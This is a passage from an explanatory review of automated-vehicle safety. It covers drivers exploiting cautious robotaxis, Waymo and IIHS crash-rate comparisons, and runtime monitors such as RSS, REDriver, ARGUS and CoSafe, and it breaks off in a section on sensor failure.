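Averages can hide large changes in a minority of drivers' behavior. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), researchers at Penn State classed 36 drivers as aggressive, moderate or defensive, then had them turn left and change lanes in a simulator among automated cars that drove defensively. As the share of automated cars rose from 0% to 75%, aggressive drivers became more likely to turn without yielding. Aggressive and moderate drivers changed lanes more assertively, while defensive drivers did not change their behavior significantly in either maneuver.

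This agrees with an earlier experiment in Ma and Zhang's *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022). They showed videos of traffic to 12 drivers of each type and asked what they would do. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver. Aggressive and moderate drivers also felt more anxious and less comfortable behind automated cars, one of which waited three seconds after the light turned green. Drivers who seem to be exploiting automated cars may therefore sometimes be acting out of irritation.

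Both studies were small, and neither exposed anyone to a real collision. People might be more careful with their own cars, or less careful when late for work. But the result is plausible, and a few aggressive drivers can cause crashes even if everyone else adapts safely.

### Marking a car as automated

Other drivers can exploit an automated car more easily if they can recognise it, which is one argument against marking such cars. SAE International recommends turquoise lamps that show when an automated system is driving. In December 2023, California and Nevada gave Mercedes-Benz permission to use them with its Level 3 system. From the lamps, a police officer can see why the person behind the wheel is reading, and other drivers can see that the car may behave differently. External displays show what the car is about to do, for instance with a message or light to let a pedestrian know it is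 stopping.

People's response to a recognisably automated car seems to depend on what they already think of automation. In a 2020 field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, drivers who trusted automated vehicles followed such a car more closely, while sceptics left more room. Neither group changed its following distance when drivers could not tell that the car was automated. In the Delft study, people with more trust also tended to stop closer to a car that looked automated, though support for this was borderline in one version of the model and weaker in the other.

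External displays carry an additional risk, because pedestrians may rely on the message instead of watching the car. In a 2020 simulator experiment by Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues, 60 people learned that a display meant the car would yield. When the display later came on but the car kept going, about a third of them walked into the road. A lamp that shows only whether a human or the automated system is driving does not signal that the car will yield.

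The main objection to marking automated cars is that other drivers will bully them. Volvo said in 2016 that it would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked for this reason. In surveys cited by Ma and Zhang, people said they would behave more aggressively towards automated cars than towards human drivers. Ma and Zhang also cite a simulator study in which researchers told participants that automated cars drive defensively. When in a hurry, these participants merged into smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones.

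A robotaxi with a sensor dome on its roof is easy to recognise even without a marker lamp. Leaving off the lamp could hide a privately owned automated car, but drivers in de Zwart's experiment adapted to automated cars they could not recognise. Making automated cars less cautious, within the law, would address the bullying more directly because human drivers would have less caution to exploit. No one has yet shown that marking automated cars reduces or increases crashes on real roads.

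### Early crashes in California

If automated cars surprise the drivers behind them or encourage them to follow too closely, this should cause rear-end crashes. Early reports from California seemed to confirm this. Favarò and colleagues studied crashes of test vehicles from September 2014 to March 2017. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that most were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the automated one, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped.

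In a later comparison cited by Ma and Zhang, rear-end collisions made up 64.2% of crashes between automated and human-driven cars, but 28.3% of crashes between human-driven cars.

These figures are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often automated cars are hit. A car that never ran into anything, never turned across oncoming traffic and never left the road would still occasionally be hit from behind, and nearly all its crashes would be rear-end collisions even if it was hit less often than other cars. To tell whether surprise is adding crashes, researchers need to count crashes per mile.

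### Crashes per mile

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made this comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those on private property, those in which a person was driving and those that were not really crashes left 736.

Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police records, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They disregarded the cost of damaged sensors, since a scrape that breaks an expensive sensor might leave only a scratch on an ordinary car. They classed 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

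The human crash rate is based on police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years as Waymo's. It excludes motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. The table shows crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The two rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.

| Crash type | Waymo | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
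|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| One vehicle only | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |

Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that estimate rests on 13 crashes and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. A large increase in rear-end crashes caused by surprising the driver behind is nevertheless unlikely, at least among crashes serious enough to report. Surprise may still cause some crashes while other features of Waymo's driving, such as gentler braking, prevent more.

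The results could be different for minor bumps. Across all companies, the researchers judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor for a police report. The low-speed bumps that Andriola and colleagues linked to hesitant turns would mostly fall into this group, and there is no good count of similar bumps between human drivers to compare them with.

### Why San Francisco looks worse

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 2.40. In Austin the rates were almost the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

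The weaker result in San Francisco may have more to do with how human crashes were reported than with Waymo's driving. Human drivers there had about as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix but only about half as many reported crashes overall, possibly because people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was also lower, at $300 compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, close to the 81% reduction in Phoenix.

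Estimates of the human crash rate also depend on which streets are included. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes, which multiplies the figure by about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs. Crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city.

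Weighting by location is reasonable, but it makes a large difference, and Waymo, which does the weighting, has an interest in the result. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in the city. That is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only about 50% below the IIHS figure for human drivers. The definitions differ, so neither percentage is exact, but Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons.

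### A high share and a low rate

Waymo's analysis by crash type shows how rear-end crashes can make up a large share of its cars' crashes even when their overall crash rate is low. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Single-vehicle crashes and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. The researchers did not report a significant reduction in rear-end crashes.

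Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, enough to show a reduction in rear-end crashes too. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The totals are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 88 | 169 |
| Vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 |
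| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 |
| All other types | 63 | 292 |
| Total | 182 | 1,023 |
| Rear-end share of total | 48% | 17% |

Waymo's cars have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than expected of human drivers. These crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers, because the reduction in other types of crash is much larger. An automated car can avoid many intersection crashes by waiting, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

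Waymo's cars often drive empty, which lowers its injury figures somewhat because fewer people can be hurt. No one was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, which was also 82%, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

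### Who hits whom

Most operators do not publish their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for them. Researchers can instead use a method called quasi-induced exposure. They treat the vehicles that others run into as a rough sample of the traffic, assuming that a car driven twice as far will be hit about twice as often. To measure how prone a group of vehicles is to causing such crashes, they divide the number of times the group strikes other vehicles by the number of times others strike it.

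In rear-end crashes between human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1, since each crash has one of each. Jang calculated this ratio for automated vehicles from federal crash reports and found 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The IIHS counts for Waymo give a similar ratio of 0.15, with its vehicles striking another in 2 crashes and being struck in 13.

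The method can mislead here because it assumes that a vehicle's driving style does not affect how often others hit it. Suppose a fleet strikes 5 vehicles and others strike it 40 times, a ratio of 0.125. If the fleet's cars start braking abruptly and are struck 80 times instead, the ratio falls to 0.0625. The fleet would look twice as safe even though its total crashes had risen from 45 to 85.

To see whether abrupt braking was distorting the ratio, Jang checked how often the automated vehicle was stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes it was stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. Jang takes this as evidence against distortion. But a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so the check could miss abrupt braking. The IIHS rates are more reassuring because they show directly that Waymo's cars were not hit from behind more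 often than human drivers were.

In other types of crash, automated vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones.

| Crash type | Automated vehicle stationary | Human-driven vehicle stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Crossing paths, both going straight | 20.0% | 0.4% |

A car that is hit while stationary may still have contributed to the crash by stopping somewhere awkward. Robotaxis stop to pick up passengers, wait for obstacles to clear and sometimes halt because their software cannot determine how to proceed. In any of these cases, another driver squeezing past could scrape the car. The figures do not separate these cases, so they are consistent both with cars that give way sensibly and with cars that block a lane unexpectedly.

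Jang also compared the mix of crash types among automated vehicles with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The result for turns is less certain because a language model classified the crashes from written descriptions, and the federal data provide no direct way to check its accuracy for that type.

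### Gaps in the crash record

Only Waymo regularly publishes enough mileage to calculate these rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Jang's data include other companies, but most of them come from Waymo. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio is 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. That suggests other fleets also rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it does not show that they crash less overall.

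Waymo's good record is not evidence that Avride, Tesla or any other operator is safe. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This difference is a reason not to treat Level 4 vehicles as one group, though it doesn't prove that Cruise was more dangerous per mile. Waymo's own record could also change as the company updates its software and moves into cities with snow.

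The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the reported points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. The companies' wording seems to have influenced the model, even though it had instructions to ignore fault. Jang therefore used the contact points for the main result, although the companies supply those as well.

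IIHS relied on the descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other. Its human readers may have been harder to mislead than the model, but if they missed as many cases as it did, Waymo's count of crashes into the vehicle ahead would rise from 2 to about 7. The rate would still be about a third of the rate for human drivers.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The IIHS sample of automated vehicles had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles and about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical test, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. It reports about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58 expected of human drivers.

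All these comparisons include human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right standard for judging whether replacing the average driver would prevent crashes, but the comparisons do not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person who is paying attention.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some crashes caused by surprise. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police records for human drivers work the same way. If a driver swerves to avoid a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count against the robotaxi unless it was also hit. Crash records also don't show how often a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

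Automated cars are also still too rare for crash records to show whether drivers adapt to them as the simulator studies suggest. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile driven by a driverless Waymo. Drivers who seldom meet such cars have little chance to learn how to exploit them. The simulator studies that varied the share of automated cars compared traffic with none to traffic in which they made up at least a quarter, a far larger share than in these crash records.

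## Watching neighbouring vehicles and overriding unsafe plans

An automated car cannot stop other drivers from following too closely or pulling out in front of it, but it can predict where they are heading and drop any plan that would lead to a collision. Engineers often give this job to a runtime monitor, which is separate software that checks the driving software's behaviour during the drive and can intervene.

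### A complex planner and a simple check

Several times a second, the driving software plans a path for the next few seconds, with a speed for each point along it. The monitor compares this path with the predicted motion of nearby vehicles. If they don't conflict, the monitor passes the path unchanged to the steering and brakes. Otherwise it corrects the path or substitutes a safer one, such as braking in lane.

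This is a form of the simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its three parts: a complex controller that normally drives, a simple controller that can replace it, and a switch that chooses between them by a fixed rule. Engineers have to prove only the simple controller and the switch safe, even if the complex controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. Uber removed a simple check of this kind from its Tempe test car when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

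A monitor catches only the failures its design covers. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), a survey of early designs, separates monitors that compare behaviour with a written rule from those that check whether incoming data resemble a neural network's training data. A monitor whose only rule is to avoid collisions will approve a plan to drive round a stopped school bus as long as nobody is in the way.

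*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes simulations in which a car was given faulty commands, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The car completed about 44% of its trips with no monitor, and the same share with a monitor that watched only for immediate driving dangers. It completed about 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether the trip could still succeed.

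Monitors also differ in how much of the traffic they cover. Most run in one car and check that car's plan against each neighbouring vehicle. A scene-level monitor compares the plans of all the automated vehicles at a junction and can send one ahead while another waits.

### A following distance with a proof

Many of these monitors take their rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that test mileage could ever prove a car safe. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that automated cars cause only one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Any change to the software would mean starting again. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 1% of the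 30 billion.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims for a car that never causes a crash. No car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because on a busy motorway other vehicles may surround it and leave it nowhere to go. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume that others will give you right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

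The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. The gap allows for a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car takes a moment to respond, then brakes only moderately.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| *v*₂ | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
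| *a* | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b*₁ | Weakest braking the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| *b*₂ | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The front car travels *v*₂²/2*b*₂ before it stops. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 and speeds up to *v*₁ + *aρ*. It then needs (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b*₁ to stop. The gap must cover the difference:

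*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b*₁ − *v*₂²/2*b*₂

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped.

In the example, *d* = 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 = 83.2 metres. A two-second gap at the same speed is 60 metres, so RSS requires the car to stay almost 2.8 seconds behind.

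If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b*₁ or harder once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will not hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than *b*₂. With several neighbours, the car works out a limit for each and keeps to the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars driving one behind another. The guarantee does not hold if the sensors misjudge the gap.

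### Caution and its cost

The required gap depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. These figures use the same speeds, response time and acceleration as the example.

| Weakest braking, rear car | Hardest braking, front car | Safe gap | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 64 m | 2.1 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 94 m | 3.1 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 139 m | 4.6 |
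| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 |

A large gap encourages other drivers to move into it. If someone pulls in 40 metres ahead and continues at 30 m/s, the gap is less than half of what the rule requires, so the automated car must brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.3 seconds, slowing by 19 km/h. The driver behind sees it brake firmly for no obvious reason, with 40 metres of clear road ahead. Once the gap opens up again, another driver can move into it.

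Looser assumptions avoid this but weaken the guarantee. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule allows for only 8, the proof no longer applies. The rear car could still avoid a crash from 83 metres back by braking at 4.4 m/s², slightly harder than the 4 m/s² used to set that gap. The 42-metre gap already depends on the rear car braking at 6 m/s², which leaves it less braking in reserve.

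Road conditions make the choice harder. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found it difficult to keep RSS both safe and usable when conditions vary and the car is unsure of them. For example, if the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² while the car ahead is still on dry road, the safe gap grows to 207 metres. Always allowing for ice would hold up traffic, but RSS can't guarantee safety on icy roads unless the car allows for it.

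Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. This is sensible because a company choosing alone has a commercial reason to prefer shorter gaps. Involving regulators would also let other road users know how much braking an automated car is prepared for.

### Whether neighbours stay within the bounds

Recordings of real traffic show that people often break the rules these monitors rely on. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in a German recording kept less than a safe distance about 8% of the time. In German and Chinese data, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in US recordings violated a three-second following rule by about 10% on average.

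These figures provide little information about how hard people brake, which the guarantee on following distance depends on. But the lane changes matter, because each one can put an automated car too close to another vehicle even when it has been driving correctly. Most such moments end harmlessly because the car in front does not brake hard just then. A monitor that treated every one as an emergency would brake often and surprise the drivers behind.

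A car ahead can also swerve instead of braking, as happened in San Antonio, and reveal a stopped vehicle. The formula does not cover this case, but a long gap still helps. If an automated car is following 83 metres behind at 30 m/s and the car ahead swerves one second before reaching the stopped vehicle, the automated car is about 113 metres from that vehicle. With a half-second response, it can stop by braking at 4.6 m/s². If it had been following with a one-second gap, it would have to brake at 10 m/s².

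Another approach is to predict everything a neighbour could legally do, rather than a single worst case or likely path. *SanDRA* (2025) uses such predictions to check a language model's decisions, and always keeps a fail-safe path to a lasting safe state. However, the area a neighbour might occupy grows with every second of prediction. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that a gentle fail-safe stop takes longer, so the car must predict further ahead and becomes too cautious. It used braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

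It is a large assumption that other drivers will act legally, since some run red lights and stop signs. A monitor that checked plans only against other drivers' legal moves would approve a plan to cross in front of such a driver, at least until the driver had visibly broken the law. But if the monitor also allowed for every illegal move, the car could not enter a junction.

### REDriver repairs the plan

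In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that makes small corrections to a plan instead of replacing it. They attached it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and used rules from Chinese traffic law, written as formulas about speed, distance and time.

For each planned path, REDriver calculates how far the car is from breaking a rule. With a limit of 90 km/h and a top planned speed of 85, the margin is 5. If the margin falls below a set threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point where this happens and calculates which quantity, such as speed or position, would raise the margin most for the smallest change. In one example, the plan would carry the car 0.75 metres past the stop line as the light turned red. For the point two seconds before that, REDriver moved the car's planned position back by 7.7 metres, so that it would slow down sooner.

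The researchers ran Apollo 100 times at each of three simulated junctions where it was known to break the traffic-light rules. The table shows how many runs complied. A higher threshold makes REDriver intervene earlier.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 35 |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

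A middle threshold gave the best results, because REDriver made some corrections too late when the threshold was too low and changed plans that were already acceptable when it was too high. REDriver made little difference at the T-junction because Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command that overrode the corrected path.

These gains are more in obeying the law than in avoiding crashes. At the first two junctions, Apollo's usual fault was hesitating at a green light, and REDriver got it moving. That could reduce the rear-end bumps that hesitation seems to cause, but the experiment did not measure them. Sun and colleagues assumed the sensor data were accurate, so REDriver would not catch a failure to recognise a red light.

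### ARGUS replaces it

REDriver depends on software with separate planning and control stages. Newer end-to-end systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a path. For these systems, *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that takes control from the driving software and later gives it back. The paper calls this a takeover, but no human is involved.

ARGUS predicts the motion of the car and its neighbours over the next three seconds. It represents each vehicle as a box that grows as the prediction gets less certain, up to twice its real size for other vehicles. If the boxes overlap and the predicted collision is not getting further off, ARGUS records a hazard. It also checks whether the car will ignore a stop signal and whether it has stalled. ARGUS overrides the driving software only after more than one alarm, so that a single bad camera frame cannot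 trigger an override. In the setting that worked best with one of the systems, control returned to the driving software after 20 clear frames in a row, or one second.

While in control, ARGUS plots a route round any obstacle and sets the speed with the same kind of car-following formula that the Delft researchers fitted to human drivers. It applies the formula to every vehicle, pedestrian or stop line that might conflict with its route and uses the lowest resulting speed.

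The researchers tested ARGUS with three end-to-end systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives results for 220 short routes with staged hazards. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time without a violation.

| Driving system | Success alone | Success with ARGUS | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
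| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 10.7 | 5.2 |

ARGUS roughly halved collisions, but the cars still had four or five per kilometre. Even allowing for a course designed to cause trouble, that rate means these systems are far from ready for the road. A poor driving system is easier to improve than a good one, so the gains may not carry over to a robotaxi.

The main results also need careful reading. Wang and colleagues report that ARGUS prevented 64.38% of violations and raised the driving score by 150.30%. The score combines distance completed with penalties for violations, and the 150.30% is the average of a 54% gain on the short routes and a 247% gain on 20 long ones. On the long routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no car completed any of them successfully.

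ARGUS intervened before 94% of the violations that the driving software would have committed, but about 36% of its interventions were unnecessary. On a real road, some of those would involve braking for no apparent reason. The fallback also uses unrealistic settings, including a braking value of 20 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, and a following time of a quarter of a second. At 15 m/s, its basic target gap is about 8 metres, while RSS with the earlier values would require 28 metres.

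### Two cautious cars in a deadlock

A monitor that protects one car can cause deadlock when several cars have one. Suppose two automated cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and their planned paths cross. Each car's monitor detects the conflict and reasonably stops the car. Neither path is clear while the other car's plan still crosses it, so both cars keep waiting and block the junction.

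Deadlocks can also follow a breakdown in communication. *A-DRIVE* (2022) describes how connected cars that have agreed on an order can still deadlock if one loses its radio link or can no longer locate itself or control its movement. It proposes that the cars detect the deadlock and resolve it among themselves by radio. This method would not work if any vehicle in the deadlock had a human driver, because all of them must be connected and automated.

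*Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes several possible roles for roadside equipment that communicates with vehicles by radio. The equipment can warn cars about a pedestrian they cannot see, do calculations for them, pass messages between vehicles, or set the order in which they cross, much as a traffic light does. A car that receives a warning still decides how to respond, but a crossing order works only if the cars that receive it follow it.

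### CoSafe coordinates the junction

*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the ARGUS team, presents a scene-level monitor called CoSafe. Most of it runs in a roadside unit with sensors, a computer and a radio. Each participating car sends the unit its position, speed and planned path, along with a processed view of its surroundings. The unit combines these views with its own, so it can detect a cyclist who is hidden from one car but visible to another. It also predicts how everyone will move over the next three seconds.

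It then runs four checks:

- **Collision:** a car's predicted position overlaps with someone else's at the same moment.
- **Stop signal:** a car will enter the area controlled by a red light or stop sign without stopping.
- **Deadlock:** stationary vehicles are waiting for one another in a circle, such as A for B, B for C and C for A.
- **Stalling:** a car has stopped for no valid reason and is not waiting for anyone.

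Cars that pass all four checks continue with their own plans. For each of the others, the unit adapts a set of typical manoeuvres to the scene and adds simple braking as a last resort. It discards manoeuvres that would leave the road or hit a vehicle it does not control. It then searches for the best combination in which no two cars conflict, and sends each car its path. The unit records which car has priority, so that priority does not keep switching between two cars. A full cycle takes about 80 milliseconds.

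The researchers tested CoSafe in CARLA on 46 routes, with two to eight automated cars on overlapping paths among other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Across seven driving systems, total violations fell by 87.8%, from 492 to 60, and collisions fell from 371 to 30. UniAD and VAD caused nearly three-quarters of the original collisions, but violations still fell by 82% among the other five systems.

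The seven systems' average driving score rose from 56 to 86 out of 100, and the average of their individual percentage gains was 70%. With CoSafe, the systems completed only 47% to 83% of routes without fault.

The researchers could compare CoSafe with ARGUS on three of the systems.

| Driving system | Collisions: alone / ARGUS / CoSafe | Deadlocks: alone / ARGUS / CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 / 10 / 2 | 4 / 6 / 1 |
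| UniAD | 142 / 25 / 12 | 9 / 18 / 2 |
| VAD | 133 / 26 / 6 | 1 / 16 / 5 |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions but raised the number of deadlocks from 14 to 40. With VAD, even CoSafe led to more deadlocks than running without a monitor. Wang and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close for any forward path to work, and CoSafe cannot make a car reverse, so it stopped them all. A blocked junction is usually better than a crash, but it creates a hazard for the next vehicles to arrive.

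CoSafe has an obvious advantage in this comparison because it has roadside sensors and the other cars' plans. A further test gives the best evidence that coordination itself also matters. When each unsafe TCP car used the same shared view to choose its own best path, the cars chose conflicting paths, and collisions rose from 21 with no monitor to 82. Choosing the paths jointly reduced collisions to 2.

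### What the simulator leaves out

CoSafe cannot override a human driver. It predicts the paths of human-driven cars and treats those predictions as fixed when choosing paths for automated cars. But a real driver who sees an automated car slowing down may speed up to go first. CoSafe can correct its prediction a quarter of a second later, but the simulations did not test how well this works with drivers who exploit cautious cars.

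The benchmark also puts several automated cars in conflict at once. That is still rare on most roads, where the unit would often have only one car to direct. Districts with many robotaxis would benefit first, and only if rival companies agreed to share their plans and accept paths from an outside system. CoSafe did reduce collisions, from 51 to 9, when cars with three different driving systems shared a route.

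When the researchers delayed the unit's radio messages by up to half a second or dropped 30% of them, TCP had between 3 and 6 collisions, compared with 2 over a perfect link and 21 without CoSafe. A car that receives no path follows its own plan. If losses are independent, the chance of losing a full second of updates at a 30% loss rate is less than 1%. But a power cut at the roadside would stop every message and leave the cars without protection unless they also had their own monitors. CoSafe also does not cover faults in a car's sensors or brakes, which need a separate safe-stop system.

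The researchers did not test an attack. A car follows whatever path it receives, so anyone who could forge the unit's messages could steer the car. A hacked or faulty car could also mislead the unit, which uses the positions and plans cars report instead of its own estimates. Cars could check each incoming path with an on-board monitor before following it. That would block the most dangerous forgeries, but it could bring back some deadlocks if a car rejected a path that was safe only because another car would wait.

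### Evidence from real roads

Some of these ideas have been used on real roads, but the evidence from those roads is about whether they work technically, not whether they prevent crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* reports that Mobileye was using RSS in its fleet of automated test cars by 2019, which shows that a real car can apply the rule while driving.

The road test most similar to CoSafe took place in Germany. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024), a server planned joint manoeuvres for three prototype connected cars in public traffic alongside human drivers. The aim was to reduce waiting, not to override unsafe plans. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) extended the method to roundabouts and narrow roads, but tested the extension in simulation.

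Other teams have used model cars. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one-fifteenth-scale vehicles that a roadside lidar guides through a junction in mixed traffic, but leaves radio delay and lost messages for later work. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) describes small connected cars that crossed a junction without stopping. Physical models test sensors and radios in a way that software cannot, but their collisions cost little and involve no occupants.

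The German test also raises a problem that neither models nor simulators can settle. For efficiency, the server sent connected cars instructions that departed from the normal priority rules. A connected car that yields its right of way to another may be following a sound plan, but a human driver behind it sees only a car stopping when it should go.

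## What the vehicle does when its own system fails

A car may also stop because part of it has broken. A driverless car (Level 4) has no driver to take over, so it must then continue or stop by itself.

### Degrees of failure

Engineers classify systems by what they can still do after a fault. The examples below are for a car in which one of two steering motors has failed.

| Design | After the fault | Example |
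|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Works at full performance | The other motor steers as well as the pair did |
| Fail-degraded | Works safely at reduced performance | The other motor is weaker, so the car stays below 60 km/h |
| Fail-safe | Stops doing its job and moves to a defined, safe condition | The other motor steers the car onto the shoulder, where it halts |

Usage varies. Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, count reduced performance as fail-operational too.

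A car can reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state, meaning a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane at night may have reached a minimal risk condition, but few people would call it safe.

The manoeuvre that brings the car to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that braking to a halt without checking the surroundings should not count as one, even if the outcome happens to be safe.

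### A lost sensor at motorway speed

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its long-range forward sensor fails. That sensor could detect a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, but the remaining sensors can detect one only within 60 metres.

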